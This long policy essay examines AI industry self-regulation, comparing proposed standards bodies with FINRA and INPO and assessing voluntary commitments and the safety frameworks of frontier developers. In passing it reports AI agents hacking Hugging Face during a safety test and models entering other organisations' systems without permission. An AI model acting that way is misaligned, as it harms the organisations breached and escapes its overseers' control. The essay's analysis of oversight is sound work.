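Regulatory capture happens when companies come to control their regulator. Axios reports that critics fear rules meant to make AI safer will entrench the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws a similar lesson from banking in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026). He would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role in overseeing AI but would not let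 them replace public oversight.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later collapsed. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts by giving public members more board seats than industry members, but the public members may have conflicts of their own. The three recommend that only money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards. Companies could then fund the shared testing equipment, where they have less opportunity to bend the rules. This seems sensible and would be fairly cheap, since writing a standard costs much less than running large tests.

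Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that AI needs guardrails, but that the dispute is over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, and several of its researchers had earlier criticised how the largest developers used a public ranking. His complaint still deserves an answer, because the three companies founding the body would define "frontier model" and so decide which companies need testing.

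The opposite problem is that important companies may never join. According to the plan, it would probably not cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, although it might if their models became capable enough. Meta signed the White House accord five days after the report, and Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes that accord as a path towards self-regulation. But a company can sign a general promise and still refuse to let a body founded by its rivals test its models. Chinese developers have even less reason to join. Members that delayed a model for tests could lose customers to companies that hadn't joined.

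The three founders could not easily force other companies to join. If they agreed not to do business with cloud companies that hosted untested models, that might be an illegal boycott. In a close precedent from securities law, *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokerages outside the exchange, without telling the brokerages why. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court let the exchange fix its members' commission rates because the SEC did supervise those.

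Government oversight therefore gives a self-regulatory body legal protection as well as a supervisor. Under Hassabis's original plan, the body might have had some of this protection when it coordinated a slowdown. A purely private Standards Authority would be in a much weaker legal position, and its lawyers would probably steer it towards testing and reporting and away from anything that limited what members could sell.

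Several other critics do not trust the industry to police itself. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but sees this as a reason for the government to change the incentives rather than give more power to the companies that respond to them.

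### Beside the older schemes

| | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms join? | Only to belong to the trade association | Not by law, but their insurance depends on it | Yes, by law | No, and membership rules are undecided |
| Who inspects? | Members assess themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | FINRA's examiners | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps also the authority |
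| What happens to offenders? | Possible expulsion, apparently unused | A bad score in front of other chief executives, and higher premiums | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Not yet set out |
| Who stands behind it? | Nobody | The NRC and the insurer | The SEC | Nobody |
| Record | Fewer accidents, but no better on pollution | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with some serious misses | Routine discipline, but missed large frauds | None |

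The founders call FINRA their model, but the planned authority is closer to Responsible Care in the 1990s in its compulsion, penalties and backing. It would improve on Responsible Care in one important way, by using outside testers and auditors from the start. A developer could no longer simply grade itself, and its rivals would have better evidence of whether it was keeping the rules. That could be enough to secure compliance from companies that really would comply if the others did.

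INPO shows that a body with few formal powers can still achieve a lot, and AI companies share some of the conditions that helped it. There are only a few of them, and a disaster at one could bring harsh laws on all. But an accident at one AI company threatens the others less than an accident at one nuclear plant threatened other operators. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's customers could switch to Claude or Gemini the same week, so a rival's accident can be good for business. The head of a badly run nuclear plant also knew that the NRC could close it, while an AI executive who gets a bad score from the Standards Authority would face embarrassment and perhaps bad press.

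The authority would also need to look at more than finished products. INPO inspects how people run a plant, all year round if necessary, whereas Hassabis's plan centres on a review in the last month before release. A model can be dangerous inside a company long before the company wants to sell it. According to 李, the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a safety test. Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security and vet key staff, but would not make either a condition of passing. Without regular access to the companies' internal work, the authority could miss dangers there, as FINRA missed the fraud that Madoff ran alongside the business it was inspecting.

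Even with good access, the inspectors would still have to work out what to measure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models: the tests soon become too easy, developers don't report the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the model changes. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can compare a plant with decades of operating experience. The authority's testers would also hold secrets that no broker's examiner ever had. With early access to every company's best model, the authority would be an obvious target for foreign spies, so it would need security at least as good as that of the companies it tested.

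Hassabis expects that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" a successful voluntary period. The history of FINRA suggests that this step needs government help. In 1938 Congress authorised brokers' associations and let members refuse non-members the discounts they gave each other, which pushed most brokers to join the main one. Those who stayed out could still deal with the public, under direct SEC supervision from the 1960s, until Congress required them to join an association in 1983.

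## Promises technology firms have made to governments, and how many they kept

Congress eventually made stockbrokers answer to a regulator, but with technology companies, governments have more often accepted promises. Two of these promises, about online tracking and disinformation, are old enough that we know what happened to them.

### Do Not Track and the disinformation code

In the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, let websites set their own rules on personal data and then checked what they did. It surveyed more than 1,400 sites in 1998. In its main sample, 92% collected personal data but only 14% said anything about how they used it. The agency warned that it might ask for a law. By 2000, 88% of the sites in a new sample had posted a privacy notice. But of those that collected personal data, only 20% even partly met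 all four of the agency's basic standards on notice, choice, access and security. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law, but Congress didn't pass one.

The next promise was about advertisers that track people from site to site. A browser with "Do Not Track" switched on sends each website a request not to track the visitor. The request doesn't block tracking, so it works only if the website honors it. In February 2012, the Obama White House announced that companies delivering nearly 90% of the ads based on people's browsing had agreed to honor it.

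Privacy groups and advertisers had not agreed on what obeying the Do Not Track signal meant. The privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting browsing data. The advertisers' trade body, the Digital Advertising Alliance, wanted to give up only some uses of the data and keep others, such as market research. Microsoft then switched the signal on by default in its new browser. The alliance said its members did not have to obey a signal that users hadn't chosen, and in September 2013 it left the group that was writing the technical standard. The group closed in January 2019 without finishing. Around that time, the search company DuckDuckGo found that 23% of the American adults it surveyed had turned the setting on, though most websites ignored it.

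A very similar signal works better in California, where the law requires businesses to honour it. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

The EU's code on disinformation also began as a voluntary agreement, in October 2018, with Facebook, Google and Twitter among the first to sign. The companies reported on their own progress. In 2020, the European Commission complained that their reports had no common measures, which made it hard to compare platforms. A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each signatory could choose which commitments and measures to accept.

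Twitter signed the 2022 version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation but left in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. There was no penalty for leaving, but the largest platforms were about to come under the Digital Services Act, an EU law with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In July 2025, the European Commission made the code part of the system for enforcing that law. Platforms can still refuse to sign, but signing helps them show that they are meeting their legal duty to reduce risks. Outside auditors check whether signers comply.

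The big platforms promised less as this change approached. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, found that they had dropped 31% of their commitments since 2022. Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or to YouTube. The platforms may have become more careful because their promises would soon have legal weight, but they may also have been responding to the new administration in Washington, which was hostile to European rules on speech.

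Twitter was still subject to the Digital Services Act after it left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million under the act, partly for keeping a poor public archive of its advertisements and for obstructing researchers who wanted its data.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the commitments as steps to take while the administration worked on regulation, and the companies said they would follow them until laws on the same issues came into force.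 President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

The three-page text left many questions open. For the first seven signers, it covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models were covered. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signer's own best existing model.

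The companies' promise to release model weights "only when intended" also left a gap. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the announcement did not explain how a company should decide whether to release them. Meta was already letting people download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were wary of doing so, but they could all sign the same commitment.

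Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been an early supporter of Do Not Track. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Mozilla's head of public policy, Griffin, called the new voluntary commitments a good but small first step and wanted outside groups to help write rules "with teeth".

### Scoring 16 companies

The most thorough check on the 2023 commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products. A company met the indicator for this promise if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

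Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. If careful readers disagreed this often, a company could easily find a reading that suited it.

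The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | What they could show by the end of 2024 |
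|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming) | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests on all the kinds of risk listed |
| Share information about risks | All 16 belonged to a forum for this, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Average score 17%, with 11 companies on zero |
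| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34%, with eight companies on zero |
| Label AI-made audio and images | Average score 92%, but half the companies did not make models of this kind |
| Report on their models publicly | All 16 reported what their models could do, and all but Apple reported uses to avoid |
| Research risks to society | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
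| Help with society's greatest challenges | None showed support for helping citizens understand AI |

The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%. The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged under 45%. These gaps are weak evidence that joining a forum or signing early makes a company behave better, because different kinds of company joined, as with the chemical companies in Responsible Care. The forum's members are large developers with staff to write safety reports, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments.

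The study also can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company selling a product would do that anyway.

### Why so many companies scored zero on security

Eleven of the 16 companies scored nothing for protecting their model weights, which is surprising because weights are some of the most valuable files an AI company has. The 11 were Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. No company earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching staff who might steal or leak the weights.

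Some of the zeros mean little because a few of the signers hardly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased ones made little sense for them. Wang and colleagues blame the White House for giving the same list of promises to companies in very different businesses.

Even for a real developer, a zero doesn't show that it broke its promise. The researchers gave a zero whenever they could find no adequate public evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it, for fear of helping thieves.

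Wang and colleagues still count silence against the companies. The companies had publicized these promises heavily and had often said that they supported transparency. The commitments were also partly meant to earn the public's trust, which is difficult to do in secret. The researchers accept that publishing every detail of a security system would weaken it. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier.

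Scoring companies on what they publish is a reasonable way to judge whether the public can hold them to their word, but a worse way to find out whether they kept it. A careful company that publishes little will score too low, and a careless one with good paperwork will score too high. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

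OpenAI, the top scorer, is another example. In mid-2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests for GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could truthfully say it had tested the model, and the commitment did not specify how long the tests should take.

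The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties, which paid people for reporting flaws, but these excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that such a programme arguably complied. He also said that OpenAI's bounty left out problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI both points for this commitment, based on evidence up to the end of that year. Either the programme had improved or they read the commitment more generously than he did.

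Companies have since made progress on sharing information with the government. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on expanded agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. These agreements are also voluntary, but government testers who have used a model don't have to rely on the company's description of it.

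### The Seoul deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. The companies agreed to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

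In March 2025, the evaluation group METR listed 12 of the 20 signers as having published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver published theirs in 2023 or 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and xAI did so in the weeks around the summit. Nvidia was also on METR's list.

The eight signers missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some had an excuse. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft in 2024, and IBM and Samsung were not trying to build the most capable models. Mistral's failure is harder to excuse, because it is France's leading AI company and the deadline was set for a summit in Paris.

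Nobody punished the companies that missed the deadline. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers at the Paris summit emphasised AI's benefits rather than its risks, so the governments that had collected the promises were no longer giving the promises much attention.

xAI met the deadline only in part. It published a draft on the summit's opening day and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version took about six. Since the draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing, it placed no limits on the ones people were using.

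Still, 12 out of 20 is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and the 12 include all the leading American developers. But publishing a policy is easy, and the other promises made in Seoul were much harder to check. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which reproduces the text, companies also had to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping the commitments and be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. They could withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it was out of proportion to the benefit to society, and each company could judge that for itself.

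A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to prove a breach of such wording. Google made the model available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. The parliamentarians had a good point about the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is much less useful to people who have already been using the model for weeks. But Google had called the first version "experimental", and the commitments didn't say how soon after a release a company must report its tests.

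### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is even shorter than the 2023 commitments, with one page of text and another of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

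*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers. The first layer is the set of internal controls that should prevent this or at least detect it. The second is a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they found.

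The example is realistic. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, and its signers agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The accord has no penalties for companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who used AI for harm. That would help against criminals, but the accord is about whether the companies control their own models.

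The signers described the accord modestly. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", according to Basu of Axios. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

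The best argument for the accord is that nothing stronger was available in September. Trump opposes new federal AI legislation, and Congress could not agree on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already made the proposals of a House task force on AI obsolete. A voluntary agreement can also let companies try different kinds of audit before a legislature chooses one, which helps if nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model.

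Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets AI developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the public suffers the consequences of AI developers' unsafe decisions, so the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies.

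Wheeler's criticism is persuasive when applied to the individual layers. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and the accord doesn't set the auditing standard. An "independent" board committee may also be less independent than its name suggests. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can replace a director who opposes him. The auditors report to the company and its board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish their findings. Wang and colleagues found much the same flaw in the 2023 commitments, which gave the public no way to learn whether companies were keeping them.

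The deadlines added on 3 December fix part of this. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, whereas the last of the new ones, for the control standards and board reviews, is 31 January 2027. If the standards are specific and the companies publish them, outsiders will at least know what the auditors are supposed to check. Vague standards would leave the companies about as free as they were in September.

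The government has been more secretive about its own process for reviewing frontier models than the signers were about the accord. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for these reviews, which the administration kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Until he does, people outside the process can't know what the companies have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

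### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more declarations followed before the accord's first deadline. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Dumfries House Principles came out in early December, two months after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences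 on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles, and that the signers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The principles call for a "human-centred approach" to developing AI. It is too early to judge whether anyone has kept either declaration, and the wording will make this hard to judge later too.

### Wording that an outsider can check

Some of these promises are easy to check and others are nearly impossible, even for someone who follows the companies closely.

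| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit (Seoul, 2024) | Yes, because the document is either public by that date or not |
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December (accord deadlines, 2026) | Only if the company names the auditor |
| Red-team models before release (White House, 2023) | Partly, from published test reports, but the promise sets no minimum amount of testing |
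| Release weights "only when intended" (White House, 2023) | Hardly ever, since a company can say it intended any release except a theft or an accident |
| Have internal controls that monitor models (accord, 2026) | No, unless the January standards are specific and public |
| Allow outside testing "where appropriate" (Paris Call, 2026) | No, because the company can decide what is appropriate |

The Seoul promise is the easiest in this table to check, but it is also one of the easiest to keep badly. A company could have met the deadline with a weak framework, and xAI met it with a draft. A government that wants good behaviour therefore needs to ask for evidence of it, not just a document about it. For red-teaming, this might mean a published report of who tested the model, which version they used and how long they had.

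Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest that, six months after signing, companies publicly report what they have done and whether they would have done it without the commitment. Applied to the accord, their advice would mean publishing each auditor's name, the questions the company asked the auditor to answer, and a summary of the findings with only the security details removed. The six companies could add these requirements to the standards due in January without a new law.

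## Safety rules that AI companies write and rewrite for themselves

The safety frameworks that companies agreed at Seoul to publish contain their most detailed promises about dangerous AI. The companies have revised them several times, so outsiders can see how some of the rules changed as the models got closer to triggering them.

### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

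OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering work itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

Staff test each new model against these thresholds. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft, and must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In 2025, OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had. The company then decides whether to release the model, release it with restrictions or stop.

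At OpenAI, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject the advice. The board's safety committee oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose most of its directors. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils but now mentions only an "appropriate governance function". At Meta, a team of leaders decides. None of the four frameworks gives a regulator or an outside evaluator a veto.

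### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the policy's central promise, which was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, required better protection against model theft and against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such capable models would need.

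The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the revisions since then. Some of the early revisions look like ordinary learning from experience. In October 2024, Anthropic began allowing up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had led staff to test often rather than well. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it decided that the level of ability it had first chosen as the threshold was not dangerous enough to need them.

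Two changes in 2025 are harder to assess. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In May, it decided that Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft added little to the risks that Level 3 was meant to address. This may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first switched on its Level 3 safeguards and had to meet it.

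In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

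Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It puts its own plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. An outside expert must review the report if Anthropic both decides that a model is "highly capable" and cuts important information from the public version.

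The revised policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety and delay until it does.

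That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or nobody can tell whether any are. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay. If it goes ahead largely because its own model adds little to the danger from everyone else's, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must publish its reasoning about competitors. These requirements are a real check on the chief executive, but they don't limit the risk itself.

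Anthropic's promises also depend on how it defines "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, specifying in July that the second test would not count AI tools that only kept progress steady while other sources of progress declined. This clarification is reasonable, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the same definition determines when outside review is compulsory and when the duties to delay apply, so Anthropic can change the reach of several promises at once by editing one paragraph.

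### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, limited which models the company could develop or release based on their risk, according to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The company could release a model only if it scored the model's remaining risk as "medium" or lower.

The April 2025 version replaced these scores with the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said it would address persuasion through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. As Fortune (2025) reported, this made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation. An appendix to the framework lists changes, but Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the list because it was incomplete.

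The same revision added a competitor clause, which lets OpenAI relax a safety rule if a rival releases a comparable model without that safeguard. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

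The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company's model creates a 2% chance of a disaster each year, and that a careful company would add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. The careful company could fairly call this a small increase. But if five careful companies relax their safeguards for the same reason, together they add one percentage point, which raises the total risk from 2% to 3%.

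OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI's own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. This condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its standards, but the limit still depends on the least careful company. OpenAI must publicly announce when it uses the clause.

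Anthropic had a similar clause well before version 3.0. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's 2025 policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. So Anthropic's promise to stop was never quite as unconditional as the company and its critics now describe it.

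### The first Critical model

OpenAI's strictest rule began to matter in August 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached it. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer.

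OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company then resumed smaller work under tighter controls, but held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough to release Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

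This is some of the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. OpenAI publicly gave its own model the worst rating, delayed parts of the work and restricted the product. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring alone needed about 20% more computing power for the work it covered. However, the framework's influence is hard to separate from the hack's, because OpenAI would have had good reason to tighten its controls after July without any framework.

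It is also unclear whether OpenAI did what it had promised. The 2025 text called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could argue that it had the safeguards by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical, so the duty to halt never applied. On that reading, a company could avoid ever halting by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards were in place. OpenAI also decided what safeguards a Critical model needed and judged for itself that Astra had them.

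Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to replace the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company considered the document, largely written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including isolated test environments during research and close monitoring of models that staff use internally. Extending the rules to the period before release makes sense, since the Hugging Face hack happened during a test.

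### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues compared the framework's second and third versions, both from 2025. The second would have raised an alarm if AI sped up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–24 rate. The third refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Google also changed its promise that it "will" update its safety arguments through further testing to "may". The third version allows Google to justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

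Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for this weaker wording. The third version improved in other ways, adding sections on models that manipulate people and models that resist human control. A company can therefore cover more dangers in its framework while promising less about each.

Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes Meta describes, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended company's network. So if a rival's model could already do the same thing, Meta would not have to stop. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have since weakened or abandoned their promises to pause.

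xAI made the most troubling revision. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and said instead that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Because the thresholds appeared only in a draft, xAI could say that it had never adopted them. But anyone who had relied on the draft would not have learned that the thresholds were gone until after a model had exceeded them.

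### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider"). One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

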